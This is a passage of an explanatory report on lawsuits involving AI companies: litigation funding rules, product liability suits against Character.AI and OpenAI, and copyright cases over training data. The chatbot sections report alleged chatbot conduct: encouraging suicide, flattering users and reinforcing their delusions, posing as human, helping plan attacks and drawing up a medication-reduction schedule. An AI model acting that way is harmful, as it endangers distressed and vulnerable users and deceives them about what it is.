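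No general federal rule requires a party to reveal who is funding its case. The federal court where Gonzalez Rogers sits requires disclosure in proposed class actions, but the addiction claims are mostly individual suits. A committee of the federal judiciary began studying a national rule in 2024.

States have moved faster. Wisconsin began requiring parties to disclose funding contracts in 2018. A Georgia law passed in 2025 makes funders register with the state, forbids them to direct a case and lets the other side obtain many of their contracts. Kansas passed a milder law the same year, under which the judge reads the full contract in private and the opponent learns only the main facts. In California, trial lawyers have backed a bill to stop private equity firms and hedge funds from dictating strategy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big LitFi Report Is a Bit Skinnier This Year*. In Illinois,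 one legal adviser warned that a bill on outside investment in law firms could in effect ban litigation finance, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan Unit Wades Into Legal Funding*.

Funding details disclosed to a judge do not always reach the public. In a dispute over healthcare providers who had left a settlement with an insurer, the judge let the providers file these details confidentially, and Bloomberg Law's *Eyeing Funders in a Settlement Opt-Out* notes that outsiders never learned the outcome. Confidential disclosure can protect a client, as it might have protected Hulk Hogan, but legislators cannot learn from it which investors are paying to change the law on social media or AI.

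In February 2025, Representative Darrell Issa proposed the Litigation Transparency Act, which would have required parties in federal civil cases to name their funders and hand over the funding contracts. He introduced a revised bill in January 2026. Senator Thom Tillis tried to tax funders instead. His 2025 bill would have taken about 41% of their profits. Senate Republicans put a version with a rate of nearly 32% into that year's budget bill, but removed it after the Senate parliamentarian ruled that it did not belong there. A tax of that size would do more than disclosure to change which cases investors support, because funders would need larger wins to earn the same return, and the riskiest claims would lose funding first.

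### Britain after *PACCAR*, and the European Union

In July 2023 the UK Supreme Court made many British litigation funding contracts unenforceable. It held in *PACCAR* that a contract paying the funder a percentage of the damages is a "damages-based agreement", which must satisfy strict rules. Few funders had tried to comply, because hardly anyone thought the rules applied to them. The law forbids these agreements entirely in opt-out competition claims, such as the one on behalf of Facebook users.

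Funders rewrote their contracts to take a multiple of the money they had advanced, and the Court of Appeal accepted this in 2025. This can leave claimants worse off. If a funder advances £10 million and is owed three times that, it takes £30 million whether the case brings in £300 million or £40 million. A 30% share of £40 million would have been £12 million. In December 2025 the government promised to reverse *PACCAR* for future agreements, and to add light regulation, when Parliament has time.

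A British case also shows that a funder does not always get its way. Walter Merricks sued Mastercard on behalf of about 46 million consumers for a sum once estimated at £14 billion, and agreed in 2024 to settle for £200 million. His funder, Innsworth, objected and began arbitration against him personally, but the Competition Appeal Tribunal approved the settlement in 2025. The arbitration may make other people reluctant to lead funded claims.

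The European Parliament asked in 2022 for EU-wide rules on litigation funding, including a presumption that claimants should keep at least 60% of any award. A market study for the European Commission found that member states disagreed about whether a new law was necessary. In late 2025 the Commission said it would not propose one. It will instead monitor how countries apply an existing directive on consumer group actions, which forbids funders from influencing those cases in ways that harm consumers.

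## Chatbots, suicide and violence: the first product liability suits against AI companies

Matthew Bergman's firm, the Social Media Victims Law Center, sued a chatbot company in October 2024, 17 months before the K.G.M. verdict. It brought the case jointly with the Tech Justice Law Project (now Tech Justice Law), an organisation that litigates and campaigns against technology companies. Section 230 looked like a smaller obstacle than in the social media cases, because it covers content supplied by someone else, and no other user had written the chatbot's messages. But judges had little guidance on whether a chatbot is a product, whether its replies are protected speech, or what its maker owes a user in distress.

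### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The plaintiff was Megan Garcia of Florida, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself that February. The *Order* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025) sets out her allegations. The judge had to assume they were true, and no jury ever tested them.

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas developed a chatbot model called LaMDA at Google. In 2021 Google refused to release it to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies. The two left that November and founded Character Technologies. Its app, Character.AI, let users chat with characters that imitated celebrities, fictional people or therapists. The characters hesitated and wrote "uhm" as people do, and many insisted that they were human. Until August 2024 the app was rated for ages 12 and up.

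Sewell began using the app in April 2023. He talked mainly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. He became withdrawn and left his basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone, but he found it five days later and told one of the characters that he could come home to her. The reply encouraged him to do so, and he killed himself moments later. A jury might have read that reply as an invitation to die, or as role-play from a program that had not detected what he meant.

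Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google. Her main claims were that the app's design was defective, that nobody had warned her of its dangers, and that the defendants had been negligent and had deceived users.

### What the May 2025 ruling decided

Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead on 21 May 2025. Character Technologies had argued in its motion that the suit resembled "earlier dismissed suits about music, movies, television, and video games" (quoted in slides from George Mason University, 2026). Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' First Amendment right to receive speech, but it still had to show that a chatbot's output is speech. She thought it had listed similar media without explaining how a chatbot resembled them. She was also influenced by a 2024 opinion in which Justice Barrett asked whether a platform that lets a language model decide which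 posts to remove is expressing any human being's choice. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage, which left the question open for later in the case.

On product liability, Conway separated the app from the words and ideas in it, which courts have generally refused to treat as products. She held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from the app's design, such as its human mannerisms and its lack of age checks or any way to block indecent content. An article on the legal site Mondaq describes the product question as still open, which understates the ruling. But her distinction will be hard to apply, because a chatbot's human mannerisms consist of words. A judge could treat a character's declaration of love as either a design choice or expression, and the case might depend on which.

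Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app, but Conway allowed two theories against it. The first was that Google had supplied a defective component, since Garcia alleged that Google had built the original model and helped integrate it into the app. The second was that Google had aided and abetted the harm, which requires actual knowledge and substantial help. Conway found it plausible that Google knew the app was defective, because its own researchers had studied the dangers of its chatbot models. Google relied on the Supreme Court's ruling for Twitter in *Taamneh*, but Twitter had offered the Islamic State only what it offered everyone, whereas Garcia alleged that Google had adapted its cloud computing to Character Technologies' needs. In August 2024 Google had also agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and rehired both founders.

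Conway doubted that the company had the kind of custody over Sewell that makes a hospital responsible for a patient's suicide. She relied instead on a broader Florida rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it must take care. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

The judge gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence about the court's power over the founders, but did not decide whether they had to face trial in Florida. The Center for Humane Technology's *Policy in Action* therefore goes too far when it says that she "pierced the corporate veil". The Center, a non-profit that had advised Garcia's lawyers, had an obvious interest in a broad reading of the ruling.

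### A settlement before any appeal

Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal early. The free speech group FIRE supported the request, arguing in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that the issue was too important to leave with one trial judge for years. Conway rejected four requests to file amicus briefs, according to Mealey's *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025). A week later she refused to allow the early appeal, partly because the case would have continued even if the defendants had won the appeal, according to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025).

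The parties then settled, and Conway dismissed the case on 7 January 2026. Legal Newsline reports that the parties released few details. Because there was no final judgment to appeal, the Eleventh Circuit never considered whether a chatbot's output is speech.

The defendants had asked for an appellate ruling six months earlier, so it is too simple to say that they feared one. An appeal at that point would have put an abstract question about free speech to three judges. Once Conway refused, they could appeal only after discovery and probably a trial with a bereaved mother as the main witness. Her refusal made settlement more attractive and a precedent less likely.

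Conway's ruling does not bind other judges, but lawyers noticed it immediately. Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* predicted that it would lead to more suits, and added that such early wins might give plaintiffs false hope. By November 2025, Bergman's firm and Tech Justice Law had six cases pending against Character.AI in federal courts and seven against OpenAI in California.

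### *Raine* and the seven suits of November 2025

Matthew and Maria Raine filed the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. They allege that their 16-year-old son, Adam, first used ChatGPT for homework, came to discuss suicide with it over the last seven months of his life, and was encouraged by it to kill himself. Their lawyers at Edelson PC wrote that his death "was not a glitch or unforeseen edge case", the Daily Journal reported. Edelson also says its investigators found that, shortly before releasing its GPT-4o model, OpenAI tried to keep users engaged by dropping a rule that required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide. OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death.

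On 6 November Bergman's firm and Tech Justice Law filed seven more suits. Four concerned people who had killed themselves: Amaurie Lacey (17), Zane Shamblin (23), Joshua Enneking (26) and Joseph Ceccanti (48). In the other three, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin claimed that ChatGPT had drawn them into delusions. The firms filed four of the suits in Los Angeles and three in San Francisco.

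All seven suits and *Raine* concern GPT-4o and harm that occurred in or after April 2025, so one investigation can serve every client. The choice of people also helps the plaintiffs' argument, because if all of them had been teenagers, OpenAI could have said that the remedy was better age checks. Brooks, a 48-year-old who does not allege that he became suicidal, makes the broader claim that the design is dangerous for adults too. The firms have not explained how they chose these seven, but they told the court that they were investigating dozens more potential claims.

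The firms also chose their courts well by suing in state court in California, the companies' home state. A company sued in its home state usually cannot move the case to federal court merely because the parties come from different states, so the suits were likely to stay before California judges, who can develop the state's own injury law. The earlier chatbot cases were all in federal courts outside California, and the firms pointed out that the state's judges would have no precedent to follow.

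### Design, warnings and the crime of aiding suicide

All eight suits claim design defect, failure to warn and negligence. The lawyers blame five features: flattery, human-like expressions of empathy, prompts that kept the conversation going, availability at any hour and a memory that stored intimate details.

California gives plaintiffs two ways to prove a design defect, and neither requires proof of carelessness. They can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that its design caused the injury, in which case the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The second route could be difficult for OpenAI, which would have to justify each feature to a jury. But the company could point out that a good memory and a friendly manner are also reasons why people find ChatGPT useful.

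To prove failure to warn, the plaintiffs must show that OpenAI knew or should have known of a danger and that a proper warning would have made a difference. Garcia had alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the risks, and Conway did not require her to show that she usually obeyed warnings.

Negligence is the safest of the three claims because it does not depend on ChatGPT being a product. Judge Kuhl rejected the product liability claims in the California social media cases, but K.G.M. still won her verdict on negligence.

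The four November suits over deaths also rely on the California crime of deliberately aiding or encouraging a suicide, and Shamblin's parents add manslaughter. The families invoke these crimes in civil court through negligence per se, a doctrine under which breaking a safety law can count as carelessness. The suicide offence requires deliberate conduct, and the law does not recognise a program as having intentions, so the families would probably have to show that people at OpenAI deliberately encouraged suicide. That is much harder than showing that they released a risky product too soon.

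### Twelve cases, or thirteen

Eight days after filing, the two firms asked the California courts to put all eight cases before one judge. In their petition for coordination, they estimated that preparing for trial would mean questioning at least 20 OpenAI employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. If each case proceeded separately, the 20 employees could face 160 rounds of questioning in total.

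OpenAI supported the request for coordination. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, another Edelson client. A firm with the best-known case that wants an early trial has reason to fear that coordination will make it wait for weaker cases. A defendant may like coordination because of that delay, and because it can then make its legal arguments once. The firms seeking coordination added that settlements in mass injury cases almost always depend on first bringing the claims together. If they are right, coordination lets one judge rule on all the cases but also makes an appeals court ruling less likely, because the cases are more likely to settle first.

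Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate the cases at a hearing on 30 January 2026. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported three days later that there were 13 of them, but the San Francisco County Superior Court's written order of 3 February lists 12, the original eight and four that other plaintiffs had filed since. The thirteenth is almost certainly a suit by Taylor Rose Knowlton, which the lawyers had included in a spreadsheet they sent to Murphy. He left the suit out because he had no evidence that they had given proper notice of it, and said they could raise it again with the judge who took over.

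Murphy's order paused every case, including any attempt to dismiss the complaints, until that judge was in place. The Judicial Council, which administers the state's courts, then ordered the cases coordinated in San Francisco as JCCP 5431, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. Appeals will go to California's First District Court of Appeal.

The group is still growing. Bergman's firm and Tech Justice Law sued in June 2026 on behalf of a mother whose daughter had confided in ChatGPT on the night of her suicide, and again in July on behalf of Michael Lines, who survived a suicide attempt. On 16 October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness. His family alleges that three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT convinced him that life was suffering and death was freedom. The plaintiffs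 in the other two, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say that ChatGPT made them psychotic and that they are recovering. Tech Justice Law expects all three cases to join the coordinated proceeding.

### Who brings the cases, and who pays

The Center for Humane Technology is an ideological backer of the litigation but does not act as counsel. In *Garcia* it taught the lawyers how Character.AI worked, researched the app's design and helped shape their arguments. It also promoted the case to journalists and discussed it with the European Commission and the national association of state attorneys general. The Center describes its strategic litigation unusually openly in a later version of its *Policy in Action* page, which says that it "helped launch" the cases against OpenAI, Character.AI and Google and that such suits are "striving to set precedents". The Center asks the public for donations but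 does not name any donors in its accounts of the litigation.

Tech Justice Law represents clients directly and also campaigns for new rules. These roles can conflict, since a family may want to settle a case that the organisation would like a court to decide. *Garcia* ended in a settlement, but nothing public suggests that the organisation objected.

Bergman's firm has experience from the social media cases, and may or may not be using Flashlight Capital's money for its chatbot suits. Other plaintiffs' firms have joined as the claims have multiplied. The Lanier Law Firm worked on *Shamblin*, Susman Godfrey on the June 2026 suit, and McKool Smith on the Hill and Works cases. Well-financed trial firms also joined the tobacco litigation late, after leaked documents had improved the odds of winning.

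Edelson began as a partner of this group but is now a rival. According to the petition, Tech Justice Law investigated the first OpenAI case in the summer of 2025, building on its work in *Garcia*, and then filed *Raine* jointly with Edelson. By November, Tech Justice Law was no longer on the case. On its website, Edelson credits only itself. It lists the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI, the first over a homicide, the first over stalking and the first over a planned mass attack, and adds "We didn't piggyback on existing litigation". The firm says it represents more families in AI harm cases than any other, and invites new clients to get in touch.

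Filing first brings a law firm publicity and therefore clients. Judges in coordinated proceedings also often give the leading roles, which carry extra fees, to lawyers who have already done much of the work. But a firm in a hurry may file a case with poor facts, lose it and leave a bad precedent for plaintiffs with better facts.

### Two estates, two firms and two courts

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut, on 5 August 2025. Both estates allege that GPT-4o reinforced, over hundreds of hours, his belief that people close to him were spying on him and trying to kill him. They say it told him he was not crazy and convinced him that his mother was one of his enemies.

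In December Edelson sued OpenAI in state court in San Francisco on behalf of First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate. About three weeks later Hagens Berman, another large plaintiffs' firm, sued in federal court there on behalf of Soelberg's estate. The state case joined the coordinated proceeding, and OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the federal case. OpenAI called the federal suit forum shopping and an attempt to recover twice for one tragedy, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

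Seeborg refused to halt the federal suit on 13 April 2026. He pointed out that a design might cause a man's suicide without causing his mother's murder, or the reverse. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* also quotes him as saying that OpenAI may have known of one risk and not the other, which matters for a failure-to-warn claim. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he wrote that OpenAI's lawyers had repeatedly misstated the law on when a federal court should give way. He did not rule on whether OpenAI was liable.

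Rivalry between the firms only partly explains the two suits. One lawyer could hardly have represented both estates, because one of them could blame Soelberg for the other's loss. As a result, OpenAI now has to defend its design in two court systems, where Seeborg and the coordination judge can reach opposite conclusions about GPT-4o under California law on the same evidence.

### From self-harm to harm to others

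Soelberg's mother was not an OpenAI customer, as far as the complaints reveal, and the newest suits increasingly concern people who never used the chatbot they say harmed them. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI under the name Jane Doe, alleging that GPT-4o had fed her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him harass her. In her complaint, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026), she alleges that OpenAI designed the model "to never say no". Her law firm, Edelson, says that OpenAI's systems had deactivated the man's account over content about mass casualty weapons, and that a human reviewer had restored it.

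OpenAI said it suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation, but Doe says she had already sent it a detailed report of the abuse. She sued on 9 April, and a judge quickly ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and give her lawyers the man's chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The order protected her while the case continued and did not find OpenAI liable.

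Edelson also represents families from Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, where a shooter killed eight people in February 2026. The families allege that about 12 OpenAI employees saw an imminent risk of serious harm in the shooter's chats months earlier, and that the company's leaders overruled them. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, and the families say the shooter opened another. In *Gavalas v. Google*, another Edelson case, the plaintiff alleges that the Gemini chatbot sent a delusional user, armed with knives, to a place near Miami International Airport.

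The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University has sued OpenAI in federal court in Florida. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

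Her case will test how much a company must know to be held liable. Under the Florida rule that Conway applied in *Garcia*, a company that creates a general and foreseeable risk may owe a duty even if it has never heard of the particular victim. OpenAI can reply that Sewell used the app himself, whereas the victims here were shot by a man who made his own decision to kill. It can also cite *Taamneh*, since it offered the killer the same service as everyone else. The widow's lawyers could answer that a chatbot composes a new reply for each user, which is closer to personal help than a feed of other people's videos. Families who can prove that OpenAI's staff had flagged a killer would have a stronger claim than hers, so lawyers have a reason to look for such cases.

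### Bad medical advice

In other suits, the user wanted practical help with an illness. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor says ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he put off seeing a doctor until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a Chinese woman allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medication that controlled her seizures, and that she died. They accuse it of practising medicine without a licence.

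Causation should be easier to prove in these cases than in a suicide case. Doctors understand what can happen when someone with epilepsy stops taking her medication, and the chat logs should record what the program recommended. But the harm came directly from what ChatGPT wrote, so Conway's distinction between design and ideas would help these plaintiffs less. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim by two people who had become gravely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. It held that the information in a book is not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check it. OpenAI could rely on that case, though the court also suggested that software might be a product if it fails to do its job.

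### OpenAI's answers

OpenAI filed its answer in *Raine* in November 2025, arguing mainly that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT caused his suicide, according to *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025). The company said that he had broken its terms of use, which require under-18s to have a parent's consent and forbid users from bypassing its safeguards. It also said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

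Misuse is a valid defence only if the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so it was foreseeable that a distressed teenager would confide in ChatGPT. But OpenAI can use the same figure to contest causation. Among so many people already at risk, some will kill themselves whatever a chatbot tells them, so each family has to show that ChatGPT made a difference to one person. A jury could see the 100 messages urging Adam to get help as evidence that OpenAI had tried to help him, but also as evidence that the system had detected the danger and continued the conversation.

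Free speech is the defence with the widest consequences. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports its supporters' argument that if chatbot output had no protection, a government could dictate what chatbots may say about gender or marriage. They compare chatbots to violent video games, which the Supreme Court protected in 2011. The law professor Eugene Volokh doubts that emotional manipulation sets chatbots apart. OpenAI has raised the First Amendment in the Florida State University case, and the widow suing the company replies that it does not shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

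The worry about censorship is serious, but it does not require courts to reject every injury claim. A court could protect a chatbot's political opinions and still let a family sue over a missing age check or a personalized schedule for stopping a drug. Calling the replies its own speech also makes it harder for a company to claim Section 230 protection on the ground that someone else supplied them. Character Technologies partly avoided this problem by relying on its users' right to listen.

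### Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses them of deceptive trade practices and of creating a public nuisance, as New Mexico had accused Meta. It alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT to families as safe and reliable while knowing it was dangerous, that the chatbot aided mass shooters and encouraged suicides, and that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use it. The state wants the court to hold Altman personally liable because, it says, he chose which features to release.

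These claims avoid several of OpenAI's best defences. Florida describes ChatGPT as an online service, a concession that would be risky in a product liability case but doesn't weaken a deceptive advertising claim. Like New Mexico, the state can also pursue that claim without proving what caused any particular injury. Some of its evidence suits the advertising claim much better than the nuisance claim. It cites an international study in which AI assistants misrepresented the news in about 45% of their answers. The study bears on whether OpenAI oversold ChatGPT's reliability, but it is poor evidence that the chatbot endangers lives.

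Florida says it relies only on state law, which should make it harder for OpenAI to move the case to federal court. The state is asking for an injunction as well as money, so a win could force OpenAI to change how ChatGPT works for millions of Floridians.

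## Copyright suits over AI training data

An author suing an AI company for copying a book has less to prove than a family suing over a suicide it blames on a chatbot, because unauthorised copying is itself the legal wrong. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate websites, although the authors had not alleged that Claude endangered anyone.

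### What a copied book is worth in court

Statutory damages in American copyright law range from $750 to $30,000 per work. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, and the minimum falls to $200 if the infringer had no reason to know they were infringing. The total does not grow with each copy the defendant makes, unlike in the White Castle case, where it grew with each scan of a worker's finger. Owners can claim statutory damages only if they registered the work with the U.S. Copyright Office before the infringement or within three months of publication.

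Without statutory damages, a lawsuit over pirated books would hardly be profitable. The Anthropic settlement covers 482,460 works. If each owner could recover only the price of one lost sale, say $15, the total would be $7.2 million, about a quarter of the value of the time their lawyers spent on the case. At the statutory minimum of $750 a work, the total would be $362 million.

Lawyers can also use registration records to identify the owners. The settlement's administrator used copyright records, book numbers and publishers' lists to send notices to owners of 99.5% of the works. Lawyers looking for people harmed by a chatbot have no such list and must advertise. Because a company downloads thousands of books in one operation, much the same evidence supports every owner's claim, which makes a class action practical.

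Some copyright owners, such as Disney, the record labels and *The New York Times*, sue often and can pay their own lawyers, so they don't need a class action or a contingency fee. Section 230 does not protect companies from copyright claims, and Napster and Grokster both lost in court to copyright owners.

The AI companies' main defence is fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, the amount copied and the effect on the original's market. Under the first factor, a use is more likely to count as fair if it is "transformative", meaning that it gives the material a new purpose.

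### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

The writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in San Francisco in August 2024. The company had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites and scanned millions of print books it had bought, according to the Authors Guild's *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case*.

Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training Claude on the books at issue was "exceedingly transformative" and therefore fair use. *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use* (Sookman, 2025) reproduces his summary, in which he also found that scanning purchased books was fair because Anthropic had only replaced paper copies with more convenient digital ones. But he held that Anthropic had no right to stock a permanent library with pirated copies. According to passages quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment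 to Anthropic* (2025), the company had kept pirated files even after deciding never to train on them again. Alsup strongly doubted that later training could excuse piracy, but he did not have to decide the case on that basis, so a company that pirated a book, trained on it and immediately deleted the file could still argue that its use was fair.

The following month he certified a class of owners of registered books in two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. In the end, 482,460 works qualified, equal to about 7% of the number of files Anthropic had downloaded. Some files were duplicates, and many other books had not been registered in the United States in time. Several Italian publishers asked the court to include their books, without success. They can still sue separately, but without statutory damages few of those claims would be worth a lawyer's time.

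### Why Anthropic paid after winning on training

The ruling on training did nothing to reduce what Anthropic might owe for the pirate library:

| Damages per work | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|
| $200 (innocent infringement) | $96 million |
| $750 (ordinary minimum) | $362 million |
| $3,109 (the settlement) | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 (ordinary maximum) | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 (wilful maximum) | $72.4 billion |

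Anthropic would have struggled to claim the $200 rate because it had deliberately used pirate sites. Per work, the settlement is about four times the ordinary minimum and 2% of the wilful maximum, so a 2.1% chance of the maximum award would by itself have justified the payment. The payment would also have been justified if Anthropic had a 70% chance of losing and a jury would have awarded an average of $5,000 a work, since its expected loss would then have been $1.7 billion before legal costs.

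The authors also had reasons to accept. The jury might have awarded the minimum statutory damages, and judges sometimes cut enormous statutory awards on constitutional grounds. Anthropic had also asked the Ninth Circuit to review the class certification, and the request was fully briefed when the two sides settled. A reversal would have left a handful of authors with claims worth at most a few million dollars. But appeals courts often decline such requests, and a trial was only months away. The Fifth Circuit had warned in *Castano* that a huge class could force a defendant to settle even a weak claim, and this class was huge, though its piracy claim was strong.

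Settling also meant that the Ninth Circuit would not review Alsup's ruling that training was fair use. That ruling does not bind other judges, but Anthropic and its competitors can keep citing it. A repeat player, in Galanter's sense, would settle to protect a favorable ruling from appeal, though no public evidence shows that this motive influenced Anthropic's decision.

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, approved the deal in July 2026. Her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) notes that owners had claimed 91.3% of the works. They gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying but kept those over Claude's output and over anything the company did on or after 25 August 2025. Several appeals against the settlement followed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update*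 (2026).

### The fee and the search for a funder

The class's lawyers, from Lieff Cabraser and Susman Godfrey, first asked for $300 million, then for $187.5 million. Judge Martínez-Olguín thought even the lower figure would be a windfall. She valued their time at $27.1 million and multiplied it by 3.75 to reward them for the risk, which came to $101.6 million, or 6.8% of the fund. At that multiple, a firm paid only if it wins breaks even with a 27% chance of winning.

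The judge's order names no outside investor. Under her court's disclosure rule for class actions, an investor in this case should have appeared in the record, though a general lender to one of the firms might not have. The closest thing to outside money was $340,000 that other lawyers had put into the litigation fund, and she refused to reimburse them. AI Law Wiki's *Bartz v Anthropic PBC* reports that objectors also cited Alsup's earlier concern about undisclosed fee-sharing among the lawyers.

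Both firms represent copyright owners in suits against other AI companies, and Susman Godfrey also worked on the June 2026 suit against OpenAI over a suicide. Asbestos fees paid for tobacco cases, and copyright fees could similarly pay for chatbot cases, though this is speculation.

### *Kadrey v. Meta*: thirteen authors and the wrong argument

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided a similar case in Meta's favour. Thirteen authors, mostly famous novelists, had sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its Llama models. Chhabria found the training highly transformative, so in his view the authors could win only with strong evidence that it damaged the market for their books.

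The plaintiffs offered two theories of harm. The first was that Llama could reproduce their text, but the evidence showed that it could reproduce only small snippets. The second was that Meta, by copying their work without paying, had deprived them of the chance to sell licences for AI training. Chhabria held that the law did not entitle them to that market, Legal Newsline reports. Otherwise every fair use would count as harm, because the owner could always have charged for it.

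In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge Chhabria thought a third theory, which he called market dilution, might have won. A model trained on novels can help people produce endless similar novels, which could compete with the originals even if they copy no sentences from them. The plaintiffs had barely mentioned this theory, and Chhabria explained that he had to decide cases on the parties' evidence rather than on his own general understanding of AI. These plaintiffs had "made the wrong arguments", according to Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case, but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors' Revenge*.

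Better evidence would have been expensive. For example, an economist could have compared sales in genres with many AI-written books to sales in genres with few. Famous novelists were also awkward plaintiffs for this theory, because a fan of a particular writer is unlikely to accept an AI-written substitute. An unknown romance author would have been a better plaintiff. If the first lawyers had chosen such a client and hired such an expert, the same judge might have ruled that training was illegal.

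The ruling did limited damage to other authors because Chhabria had not certified a class, so it bound only the thirteen plaintiffs. He had also told later plaintiffs what to prove, but other judges may not accept his theory. Alsup had rejected it, likening it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well creates competition for authors.

The authors' claims over Meta's use of BitTorrent, a system whose users upload files to one another while they download, are still pending. Chhabria allowed the authors to add them in January 2025. Van der Sar, in *Rightsholders Can’t Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta’s Seeding Defense*, reports Meta's argument that the uploading was an inseparable part of a fair use. In June 2026 the authors asked Chhabria for permission to appeal immediately to the Ninth Circuit, and they were still seeking review in late August, according to Ryan,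 Baptista and Lee (2026), in *AI Litigation Roundup*.

### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*: the first appellate ruling

The first American appeals court ruling on AI training and fair use came in Thomson Reuters's suit against Ross Intelligence, a start-up building an AI search engine for lawyers that did not generate text. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, sued Ross in 2020 for training the engine on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in court opinions. Ross closed in early 2021 but continued to defend the suit.

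The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, first left fair use for a jury. But in February 2025 he ruled that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes and that its copying was not fair use, the ABA Journal reported. Unlike Alsup and Chhabria, he counted harm to a potential market for AI training data. He also allowed an early appeal, while Judge Conway refused one in *Garcia*.

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit upheld his decision. It called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. The court considered Ross's use only minimally transformative because it served a rival product. On 2 December the court refused to rehear the case, and Ross plans to ask the Supreme Court to take it, according to Faisal's *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (2026).

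Madigan (2026), who speaks for copyright owners, reads the ruling broadly in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. There are good reasons to read it narrowly. Ross competed directly with Westlaw, whereas Claude does not substitute for a particular novel. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, adds that headnotes involve relatively little creativity. That would normally help the defendant. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court was wrong to let copyright cover headnotes at all.

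The ruling binds federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. Many large companies, including Meta, are Delaware corporations, so copyright owners can choose to sue them there. Thomson Reuters won this precedent against a defendant that had closed five years earlier and could offer little money to settle.

### *The New York Times v. OpenAI*

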